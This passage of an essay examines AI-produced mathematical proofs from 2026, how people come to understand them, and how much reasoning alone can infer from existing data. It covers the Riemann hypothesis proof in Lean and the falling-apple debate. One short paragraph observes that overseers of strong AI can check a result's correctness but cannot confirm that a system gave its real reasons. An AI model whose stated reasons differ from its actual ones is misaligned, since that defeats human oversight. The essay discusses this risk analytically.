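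Lichtman, Terence Tao and colleagues developed this into a method based on *Markov chains*, random processes in which each step depends only on the present position. Dividing the three contributions by ln 12 gives probabilities of 28%, 28% and 44%. A random walk that starts at 12 moves with these probabilities to 12/2 = 6, 12/4 = 3 or 12/3 = 4, and continues from there in the same way. Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of visiting each member therefore cannot add up to more than 1. With a suitable walk, these chances are comparable to the terms of Erdős's sum, so the sum is limited too.

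The method also proved a second conjecture from 1966 and gave a short proof of the one that had taken Lichtman four years. Tao thought the AI's paper had brought out a closer connection between the structure of whole numbers and Markov processes than anyone had made explicit, though he saw hints of it in earlier work. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that people had neglected because of their taste and conventions, a comparison that recalls move 37. Students of number theory routinely learn the identity about divisors, so in this case experts had had the main ingredient for decades.

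OpenAI's proof about *Hilbert's tenth problem* departs from the usual approach in a similar way. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about fractions remained open. The natural plan was to describe the whole numbers using equations in fractions, but nobody found a suitable description. With one, an algorithm for fractions would also work for whole numbers, so no algorithm for fractions could exist either.

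The model's proof does not use one. It supposes that an algorithm for fractions exists, then alternates between searching for a whole-number solution and putting a growing series of questions about fractions to the algorithm. If there is no whole-number solution, one of the algorithm's answers will eventually show this. The process therefore always gives the right answer about whole numbers, so the supposed algorithm cannot exist. The proof keeps the problem and its rules the same but drops an assumption about how the problem had to be solved.

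We should be careful about concluding that machines are less limited by habit than people. The model failed on about nine in ten of the problems it attempted, and nobody has studied how often its own habits caused these failures.

### Devices without a known precedent

To find out how much in the October release was new, Xie examined 38 of the 372 problems, chosen for their prominence. An AI system read each proof, identified up to three devices that made it work, and compared them with earlier mathematics. Xie graded a device *new* if the AI system found no precedent for it, even if all its parts were classical, and a *new combination* if only the way it combined known parts was new. Many problems received mixed grades, so Xie gives no totals, but the labels in the tables fall roughly into four groups.

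| Label | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New throughout | 16 | Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions |
| Partly new or nearly new | 12 | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis |
| Combination | 9 | Hilbert's sixteenth problem, on closed loops in certain flows |
| Incremental | 1 | Universal computation in fluid flows |

New devices are thus more common than the quasi-Riemann proof suggests. The grades are provisional, however, and some probably overstate the novelty of the model's work, because a device can look new when the paper omits the earlier work behind it. In a proof about fast-moving charged particles, for example, the summary of the model's reasoning mentions related work by Christophe Cheverry and Slim Ibrahim six times, but the paper never mentions it.

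The best candidate for a strange new object is in the proof of the *Unique Games Conjecture*. The conjecture can be explained with a network of clocks, where each link requires one clock to be a certain number of hours ahead of another. If all the requirements are compatible, we can easily meet them by setting one clock and following the links. The conjecture is about telling apart two other kinds of network, those where almost all the requirements can be met at once and those where hardly any can. It says that this is as hard as any problem in NP, provided the clocks have enough hours.

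Proofs of this sort usually need a *code*, a longer way of writing a value that lets a few random checks expose a false entry. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for most of her career, read the proof on the night of the release. Her husband published her messages about it in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called this "some alien craziness".

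Her description is the clearest case of an expert finding a machine's idea foreign, but it is only a first impression. She also complained that the paper was too badly written for anyone to read without AI help, so some of the strangeness may come from the writing. The code has a familiar purpose. Complexity theorists had already designed the "long code" and the "short code" for similar proofs, and according to Xie, the new code lets the model apply an existing theorem unchanged. The code looks like a very odd discovery within an established style, which Boden would call exploration. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code.

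### Breadth, speed or better guesses

These proofs are consistent with the view that AI has only more knowledge and more time. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a theorem about players who share quantum entanglement and play many copies of a game at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that OpenAI's proof of the stronger version starts where his paper stopped. It then uses tricks that specialists in two other fields, operator theory and functional analysis, probably know "in some collective fashion". Perhaps nobody who knew those tricks was working on his problem.

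Roman Sauer had a similar experience. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he repeats a common saying that each mathematician has only a few tricks. One of his own is to replace a curved space by a related object from the study of long-run averages. He found it in two solutions by OpenAI's model, which has almost every mathematician's tricks. He calls both solutions "deeply creative" and says the problems they solve could hardly be further apart.

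Breadth can also connect fields with no obvious subject in common. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, and it is *amenable* if one can take fair averages over it. Mathematicians had long disagreed about whether one famous example, Thompson's group *F*, is amenable. The model proved that it isn't by using a 1983 theorem of Yoav Benyamini and Yaki Sternfeld about balls in infinitely many dimensions. They showed that one can move the points of such a ball in a controlled way so that every point shifts by at least a fixed distance. If *F* were amenable, one could use its averages to find a point that hardly moves, which the theorem rules out. Anyone could have applied the theorem to *F* after 1983, but few experts on one subject would have been thinking about the other.

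Yet breadth and speed alone would not have been enough. Suppose a solver knows 1,000 established methods and a proof requires a particular four of them. There are about 41 billion sets of four. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that a typical result in the release took between 1 and 20 million tokens, or fragments of words. Even at one token per set, a model could consider at most one set in 2,000, and deciding whether four methods fit together takes far more than one token. The model's generator must therefore have been good at guessing which methods belong together.

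Some models also seem to make better guesses than others. Yuen had set GPT-5.5 to work on his problem a month before he saw OpenAI's proof, and it made little progress. GPT-5.5 presumably knew most of the same literature, but Yuen doesn't say how long it ran, so this is only suggestive.

Human breakthroughs also consist largely of known ideas, so it would be inconsistent to call combining them genius in a person but mere search in a machine. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on other mathematicians' discovery that the theorem would follow from a conjecture connecting two kinds of mathematical object, and on methods that many people had developed over decades. Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that one of the October proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics.

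A proper comparison would apply the same grades to human and AI proofs. Nobody seems to have taken 38 celebrated human proofs and sorted their devices as Xie sorted the model's. If most of those also turned out to be combinations, the AI proofs would look normal. The share of counterexamples is one of the few features anyone has compared, and it is similar for AI and humans.

Machines may also be reaching results for which mathematics was already prepared. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes this as a problem that computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P and NP. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant stays easy to compute as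 the table grows, but the proofs show that the permanent does not. The two releases on the same day resemble the multiple discoveries that Merton counted. If the systems worked independently, the result probably didn't depend on one system's own way of thinking, although both had learned from much the same human literature.

### New theories and new questions

Mathematicians invent concepts that reorganise a subject, as well as proving theorems. Alexander Grothendieck proposed *motives* in the 1960s as a common source for several theories about shapes defined by equations. Peter Scholze introduced *perfectoid spaces* around 2011, which let mathematicians move problems from one kind of number system to another where the problems are easier. Xie looked for a theory of similar scope in the 38 cases and found none.

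David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a company, thinks concepts matter more than theorems. His essay *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) describes one of his own best results as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminary definitions are right. Most of the insight went into those definitions, and a list of solved problems would hardly show it. He wrote this in April, before the largest results, but the point still applies.

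Posing questions is another gap. Nicholas Williams, who also contributed to the collection by Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians first have to work out what the good conjectures should be. djbinder's count cannot measure this, since a problem that nobody has posed does not appear in papers. The October release cannot measure it either, because OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems that people had already formulated. The absence of new questions therefore mostly reflects the task and is little evidence that the model could not have posed any.

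The absence of new theories is somewhat better evidence, because the model was free to develop one if a proof required it. But mathematicians usually recognise a theory by what others later do with it, and that can take years, as it did with Kekulé's ring. Some techniques from the AI proofs have already been useful beyond their original problems. The technique from the unit distance problem disproved a second conjecture within a week, and the primitive-set method settled several questions. One October proof used a lemma about simplifying logical formulas for circuits with three layers, and Xie then used the lemma to obtain a bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers.

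In these three cases, people recognised that a device was worth reusing and chose where to apply it, sometimes with AI help. If a model did this across many problems, naming the objects that kept recurring and studying their other properties, it would be doing much of what mathematicians call building a theory.

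## Can people understand what AI has proved?

In 2026 it became common for a computer to confirm that a proof was right before anyone understood it. These proofs are a good place to look for ideas beyond human understanding, because the computer has already ruled out error, which people usually suspect when nobody can follow an argument.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check requires no understanding of what the theorem is about or which steps matter most.

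A proof that Lean's kernel accepts may not explain why the theorem is true. For example, the first four odd numbers, 1, 3, 5 and 7, add up to 4², and the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². One proof shows that this is true for *n* = 1 and that adding the next odd number always gives the next square, because *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)². Lean accepts this proof immediately. Another proof starts with nine dots in a 3 × 3 square and adds seven more along two sides and the corner between them, which makes a 4 × 4 square. Someone who has seen the dots knows why the sum involves odd numbers and can try the same idea on cubes.

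In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check, from intelligible proofs, which contain ideas that people can grasp, pass on and use to make further progress. For most of history, logical proofs were also intelligible, because nobody could write an enormous formal argument without first having the ideas behind it. With AI systems, a proof can be logical without being intelligible. Even before AI, mathematicians could have important ideas without complete logical proofs. William Thurston had profound ideas about three-dimensional spaces, but critics complained that his incomplete proofs could keep others from making progress.

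A formal proof's length is a poor guide to its depth. In November, the mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed to a Lean project that confirmed the Riemann hypothesis for all zeros up to a height of 10^8, a result nobody had doubted. The code ran to 240 million lines, or 66 million without comments and blank lines. The first Lean proof of the full hypothesis, which covers infinitely many zeros, had 17 million lines.

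### Landau-Siegel zeros

One of OpenAI's October proofs was hard to read at first but became easy within weeks. It concerns *L-functions*, relatives of the Riemann zeta function that describe the remainders primes leave when divided by a fixed number *q*. Each L-function has a rule χ that gives every prime a value of +1, −1 or 0 depending on its remainder. For *q* = 4, the primes 5 and 13 leave a remainder of 1 and get +1, while 3 and 7 leave a remainder of 3 and get −1. In the long run, about half the primes get +1 and half get −1.

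A *Landau-Siegel zero* would be a number just below 1 at which such a function equals zero. If one existed, nearly all primes over a long range would get −1. "What Siegel zeros say is, something crazy happens," the number theorist Andrew Granville told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. He and others had spent decades trying to prove that none exist.

OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis also excludes these zeros, but the company released a separate proof of only nine pages. Banks (2026), in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*, calls it terse and explains each step. In outline:

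1. Suppose a zero lies very close to 1. Then χ(*p*) = −1 for nearly all primes *p* up to some large limit.
2. For each such prime, a certain whole number *d* has no square root among the remainders on division by *p*. It follows that the *p*th power of *a* + *b*√*d* equals *a* − *b*√*d*, apart from a multiple of *p*. With *d* = 2 and *p* = 3, for example, (1 + √2)³ = 7 + 5√2, which differs from 1 − √2 by 6 + 6√2, a multiple of 3.
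3. From many numbers of a similar form, one can build a single large whole number that is not zero. Because of step 2, high powers of all these primes divide it.
4. A separate estimate limits how large this number can be. To be divisible by all those prime powers, it would need roughly 16 digits for every 13 that the estimate allows, which is impossible.

Banks dated his account 11 October, five days after the release. Claude helped him write a first report and an expanded draft, and he then went through the argument line by line. OpenAI's version gave no figure for how far from 1 the zeros must stay. Banks showed that the distance is at least 0.003/ln *q*, or about 0.00013 when *q* is 10^10.

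Simpler proofs soon followed. *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Kerr, 2026) replaces the construction in step 3 with the pigeonhole principle, that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. Kerr's pigeons are polynomials and his holes are patterns of remainders. He then applies a theorem from 1981. He acknowledges ChatGPT's help with the mathematics. Ben Green of Oxford reached another version through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model, and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Terence Tao, who posted a sketch of the argument on 19 October, called Green's version "particularly elegant". Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, then produced a three-page proof using Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. He said that he had been aiming for more elementary tools and that the proof became shorter as a result.

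*An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Guo, 2026) goes further in that direction and raises the constant from 0.003 to 0.01. This version requires only polynomial arithmetic, ordinary sums and integrals, and a few classical theorems about remainders, all of which an undergraduate can learn. Guo also traces individual steps to Kerr, Green and others, and describes the main mechanisms as established methods.

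The idea was therefore always within human understanding, though like the Sussex team's radio circuit, it was harder to find than to understand. People could probably have found it in principle, but perhaps not in practice, since capable people had looked for a proof for decades.

Tao wanted to learn which arrangement of the argument works best, so in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) he proposed a comparison based on a problem that goes back to Gauss. Nine numbers, the smallest being 1 and the largest 163, have a certain property connected with unique factorisation. Kurt Heegner published a proof in 1952 that there is no tenth, but one can set his proof aside and ask how large a tenth each new argument would allow. A lower limit would indicate a stronger argument. In 1976 Dorian Goldfeld's method gave a limit of about e^7000, a number with more than 3,000 digits, and a later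 refinement reduced it to e^55, which has 24 digits. Working out such limits is tedious for people but suits AI. Tao presented the challenge as a way of using AI to improve people's understanding instead of replacing it.

### The 17-million-line proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a much harder case. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it, together with a generalised version for L-functions. He released about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) says that this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. A written version would not have helped much. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly seven years to read at a hundred pages a day.

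Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof that an AI system produces. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day:

- *Does the formal statement say what the hypothesis says?* It comes from Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted it.
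- *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- *Does it prove that statement and not an altered one?* Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
- *Does it exploit a bug in Lean?* Several separately written checkers accepted it, and two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of the checkers took about 28 minutes to go through the full proof. At that point nobody, including Alpöge, could have explained the whole argument.

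His announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives some information about who contributed what. The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to count solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov's method depends on *multiplicity*, the number of times a polynomial vanishes at the same point. For example, (*x* − 2)³ vanishes three times at *x* = 2. A polynomial of degree 100 can vanish at no more than 100 points, or no more than ten if it vanishes ten times at each. Higher multiplicity therefore gives a tighter limit on the number of solutions. Mathematicians show that a polynomial vanishes several times at a point by differentiating it, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

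Alpöge writes that he was working towards combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right place to apply them. This led them to consider *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. In this proof, each lift plays the role of one more unit of multiplicity. Claude then suggested chaining together √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, so a sum up to a million would use a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He says that Claude had dozens of ideas like this and far outpaced him near the end.

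In hindsight the number is less mysterious. Stepanov's own argument also uses a multiplicity of roughly the square root of the size of the number system, so √*X* is the value to expect by analogy. Alpöge himself asked what else it could be. It is more surprising that anyone would try to carry out such a long construction. The story also depends on the word of someone employed by Claude's maker, who admits that Claude did much of what he describes. Still, the idea can be explained in a paragraph, and it derives from earlier human work.

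It is also related to the Landau-Siegel proof. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI published the determinant argument that Banks and others soon simplified, and ends on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis. So within six weeks, a person and an AI system had understood a machine's idea well enough to build on it.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic released a much shorter version of the proof. It has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The new version proves the same five theorems, and the compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day.

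Rubinstein also used Claude, Codex and Gemini to help write a guide for readers who know classical number theory. The first version appeared the day after the announcement and had 164 pages. The second, a day later, had 265. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it fully proves. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

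### Waste, breadth and ideas too large to hold

A proof can be unreadable because it contains a lot of unnecessary material, because it uses more mathematics than any one person knows, or because some of its ideas have more interacting parts than a person can hold in mind. Only ideas of this last kind would be beyond human understanding.

At least 98% of the first version was unnecessary. Someone reading a thousand lines a day would need 46 years to finish it, but only ten months to finish the readable edition, which is less than 2% as long. Length is an imperfect measure of clarity, though. The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one, presumably because people need some material that a proof checker doesn't.

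Shortening a proof does not necessarily reduce how much mathematics a reader must know to follow it. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures connecting different parts of mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Sernau's version rewrites the same argument, so a reader probably still needs most of that background. By contrast, the people who simplified the Landau-Siegel proof replaced advanced tools with elementary ones. Alpöge expects massive simplifications of his proof too, but they have not appeared yet.

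Mathematicians have handled proofs too broad for one person before by dividing the work. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about a hundred mathematicians and tens of thousands of pages. Specialists understand the parts, and people can describe how they fit together, though probably no one has mastered every detail. The Riemann proof may end up in the same position, too much for a single reader in practice but understandable to people working together.

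It is too early to say whether the proof also contains ideas that people cannot understand. The fact that it has been shortened is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because Claude did much of the rewriting. A machine can compress an argument that no person understands, and a short proof may still contain a step with hundreds of interacting parts. The place to look for such ideas is in Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses. If specialists can explain them within a few months, the proof will resemble the Landau-Siegel one on a larger scale. If specialists still cannot understand one of them after years of work, and it involves many quantities that cannot be treated separately, that would be some evidence of a limit on human understanding.

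### Whether an unexplained proof is an insight

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede doubt that OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow counts as a solution at all. They compare it to the answer 42 that the computer gives in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. They grant that the Lean proof gives certainty, but mathematicians also want to know what makes a theorem true. They made a similar case in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. A traditional proof lets people believe a theorem without relying on anyone else's word, because in principle they can go through the proof themselves.

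This last point is less convincing than the one about understanding. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks on the Riemann proof, using scripts Rubinstein has published. Most mathematicians who cite a difficult theorem rely more on other people's word than someone who reran those checks would. But rerunning them would only make people more certain that the theorem is true, not help them understand why.

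Other mathematicians share De Toffoli and Duede's priorities without accepting their verdict. Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof that he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari replied in a blog post, Persiflage's *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), by asking whether Alpöge should have thrown it away. Calegari tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he thinks Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Borrowing an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, he says Alpöge found a book in an infinite library and took it off the shelf, so everyone can now try to read it. He concluded, "Now the work on RH can begin." He later agreed with a reader that the library image, as he had worded it, gives Alpöge too little credit.

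The image also understates the generator's ability. Almost all the books in such a library are nonsense, yet Alpöge and Claude found a proof in six weeks, so something in the process must have been very good at choosing where to look.

A proof can also matter straight away, even if people never understand it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of them are now theorems. Yates compares the event to move 37 and suggests that producing proofs may no longer be what holds mathematics back. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, sees a more dangerous advance. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI.

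Tao treats proving as one stage of the work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, he ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. A proof that certain idealised fluids can develop infinite speeds in finite time came first, with a paper that people could read. A related proof for the Navier-Stokes equations had a clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. He expected digestion to take time, but thought having a human author to talk to would help. On this view, a result becomes more digested as people explain it, connect it with other results and find its natural place in the subject.

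The order of these stages has changed. Computational Complexity (2026), a theoretical computer science blog, observed in September that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, objects that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are well known. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, calls OpenAI's October papers "atrociously written" but finds tremendous ideas in them. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, have invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help improve those papers. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants universities to credit new and compelling explanations the way they have credited solutions to open problems.

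By De Toffoli and Duede's standard, the Landau-Siegel proof was closer to a mere answer at the start of October and had become a solution by the end of the month, although the machine's central idea had not changed. Whether people can understand a proof therefore depends partly on how it is written up and on what its readers know, so a proof that nobody can read may still contain a familiar kind of idea.

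An insight can either solve a problem or explain something. The Riemann proof solves a problem, and Lean confirms that it does. It is still undecided whether the proof explains anything. De Toffoli and Duede are right that something important is missing, but calling the proof "empty" seems too strong, because people are already learning from it.

### When AI does the explaining

Many of the people who understand these proofs learned them from AI. Kerr told Quanta Magazine that he generally does not read AI papers directly. Instead, he asks an AI system for the new ideas or the big picture, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author about a paper.

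The comparison seems fair. A student who learns relativity from a good teacher understands it as well as one who learns it from a book, and an AI could be that teacher. AI may even help people understand more ideas in practice, because it can explain the same step twenty times, in terms that suit a particular reader.

It is harder to tell how much the reader has understood. One sign of understanding would be varying an argument or applying it elsewhere, and the Landau-Siegel papers do both. But Green claims no originality for his, and AI systems helped with most of the papers, so some of the understanding may belong to the mathematician and the AI system together. Banks offers better evidence, since he checked every line and takes full responsibility for the result.

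The explanation may also be wrong even when the proof is right. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. Lean had certified only the code, not the text that people would read. Someone who learns the Riemann proof from an AI-written summary may likewise come away with a clear and satisfying argument that the Lean code does not contain. Rubinstein's guide reduces this risk by stating which inputs it takes from the Lean version and what it leaves unproved.

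AI is not yet a dependable critic of proofs either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft of a different proof of the same hypothesis appeared, written without AI. Within hours, readers had used AI models to report problems in it. Calegari was sceptical of the draft but gave such reports little weight on their own, because ChatGPT often presents easily fixed errors as serious.

People who oversee strong AI systems face a similar difficulty. A checker can show that a result is correct, but not that the system has given its real reasons. Researchers could test whether an explanation has worked by using the method that Schut and colleagues used with the chess grandmasters. Mathematicians would study a proof with an AI tutor and then, without it, try to repair a damaged version or prove a related theorem. Nobody seems to have done this with the proofs of 2026. A three-page proof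 that uses elementary tools at least allows a simpler test, because a number theorist can read it without the AI's help.

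## How far reasoning can go without new experiments

A mathematician can establish that a theorem is true by proof alone, but a scientific theory also has to be tested against observation. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity are both mathematically consistent, so checking proofs can't show which one describes the planets' motion. The AI proofs of 2026 are therefore a poor guide to how fast a much better reasoner would make progress in physics or biology. That depends partly on how much it could infer from existing evidence.

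### Three frames of a falling apple

In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky made the boldest claim about how far reasoning can go without new experiments. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second. The changes, read as ones and zeros, form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 bits in each cell, or about 4.2 million bits. More grids follow at ten-year intervals. Researchers work out that the grids show objects in a five-dimensional space, and then infer much of its physics. To avoid fooling themselves, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and check whether the students' theories predict the other 224. The senders think so slowly that half a billion years on Earth are about three days to them.

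Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still judge Newton's theory more likely.

The researchers in the story succeed because Yudkowsky wrote it that way, so their success is not evidence. Even they need new data, since the third grid forces a major change in the physics they had inferred from the first two.

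### Counting bits of evidence

One *bit* of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. A hypothesis with a prior probability of 2^-*k* starts with odds of about 1 to 2^*k*, so it needs about *k* bits to reach even odds.

In *Einstein’s Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky considers 100 million hypotheses, one of which is right. A test that wrongly passes one hypothesis in a million provides about 20 bits of evidence and leaves about 100 wrong candidates. With 27 bits, fewer than one wrong candidate remains on average, and the right one has a probability of about 57%.

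Yudkowsky uses this to defend a famous remark by Einstein. In 1919, when astronomers were about to test general relativity during an eclipse, a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the result contradicted the theory. Einstein said he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein needed a great deal of evidence to pick the right equations out of all the possible ones, and that it would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough to think of the theory but not enough to trust it.

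Some readers objected that many theorists trust their hunches and that Einstein may have been the lucky one. Luck can explain only a small part of his success. Suppose each of a thousand physicists is ten bits short, meaning each has narrowed the possibilities to 1,024 and picks one at random. There is a 62% chance that at least one is right. But a thousand guessers can make up for only about ten missing bits, and a million for about twenty. Nobody knows which guess is right until an experiment singles it out.

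By this count, a webcam seems to provide more than enough data to pick out a theory of physics. A frame of high-definition video contains about 50 million bits. If a computer program for the theory takes a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, one frame has thousands of times as many bits as a reasoner needs.

The trouble is that bits of data are not necessarily bits of evidence. An observation *D* favours theory *A* over theory *B* by

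log₂[P(*D* | *A*) / P(*D* | *B*)] bits,

where P(*D* | *A*) is the probability of seeing *D* if *A* is true. If both theories predict the same picture, the ratio is 1 and the picture provides zero bits, however many pixels it has. Yudkowsky acknowledges this limit in the story, but thinks it is much further away than people imagine.

### Why the webcam cannot tell Einstein from Newton

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Newton's theory says that masses attract one another, but in a video of two falling apples, neither moves towards the other. If the apples weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each of them only about a nanometre in ten seconds, and the force of a gentle breeze is billions of times stronger. To explain the fall by attraction,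 a superintelligence would have to suppose that something about 10^25 times as heavy as an apple lies outside the picture. To measure the attraction between metal balls in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and a closed case to keep out moving air.

General relativity is further out of reach. At the surface of a planet, its effects are roughly of size *GM*/(*rc*²), where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *r* are the planet's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. For the Earth, in metres and seconds, this is

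(3.99 × 10^14) / (6.37 × 10^6 × 8.99 × 10^16) ≈ 7 × 10^-10,

or 7 parts in 10 billion. After a fall of one metre, the two theories therefore disagree about the apple's position by about 0.7 nanometres. If each pixel covers two millimetres, that is about a three-millionth of a pixel.

Suppose every frame shows the apple after a one-metre fall and fixes its position to within about a pixel. The usual formula for random measurement errors then gives about 9 × 10^-14 bits of evidence per frame. At 30 frames a second, the webcam would need about 12,000 years to collect one bit. Even this overstates the evidence, because a very slightly stronger pull under Newton's theory would produce the same fall.

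Atomic clocks can detect the effect within a day. Clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second a day on clocks on the ground, or roughly 4 parts in 10 billion. No amount of intelligence can correct for the webcam measuring the wrong thing.

Yudkowsky wrote only that the machine would have general relativity under consideration. Titotal takes him to mean that it would give the theory a fairly high probability, which the arithmetic refutes, but what Yudkowsky wrote is easier to defend. One of titotal's own rival explanations for the falling apple is that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Einstein started from nearly the same thought, that someone in a closed cabin cannot tell gravity from acceleration. A machine that had already explored the mathematics of curved spaces might get from there to his theory. But his theory would be one of many that fit the video equally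 well, and the machine would have no way to recognise it as the right one. Since that recognition is part of an insight, the machine's insight would be incomplete.

Titotal also reveals that the post's two pictures, of an apple and some grass, came from computer graphics software that used neither theory. A machine that confidently inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about how they were made.

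### Answers that existing data already contain

As titotal concedes, no real AI system would have to start from three frames. It would start with centuries of published measurements, some of which contain answers that people took a long time to see.

General relativity explained an observation that astronomers had already made. They had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by 43 arcseconds a century, or about a hundredth of a degree. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that careful thinkers could therefore tell that Einstein's theory was right well before the 1919 eclipse observations. It says scientists prefer new observations because they know how easily people adjust a theory to fit old ones. A more reliable reasoner might not need that precaution.

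That is partly right, but Mercury also shows the danger of relying on reasoning alone. Astronomers had known for decades that Uranus was straying from its predicted path when Urbain Le Verrier inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. Le Verrier later discovered Mercury's discrepancy and explained it in the same way, but the unseen planet he proposed, named Vulcan, did not exist. Both inferences were reasonable at the time, and astronomers had to look through telescopes to find out which was right.

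Protein structure prediction is the best recent case of finding an answer in existing data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Sequences from many species therefore contain clues about which parts of a protein touch. Biologists already used these clues, but AlphaFold 2 extracted far more information from them when it predicted its 200 million structures.

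Amodei cites AlphaFold as a proof of principle for what intelligence can add to biology, but the example also supports titotal's argument. AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over about fifty years with purpose-built instruments. Its developers could show that it worked because laboratories had measured other structures but not yet published them. The existing evidence was enough to determine the answers, but only because people had spent decades collecting the right kind.

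Sometimes the missing step is a clever question. Tao gave an example in *Terence Tao*, a 2026 interview with Patel. Researchers wanted to know how often scientists read the papers they cite. They looked for small misprints in references and counted how often later papers repeated them, which showed how many scientists had copied a reference without checking it. The misprints were already in published papers. Patel calls the conclusions that people could draw from existing data but haven't yet a "deductive overhang". Nobody knows how large it is, since measuring it would require drawing those conclusions first.

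### The same orbits, two theories

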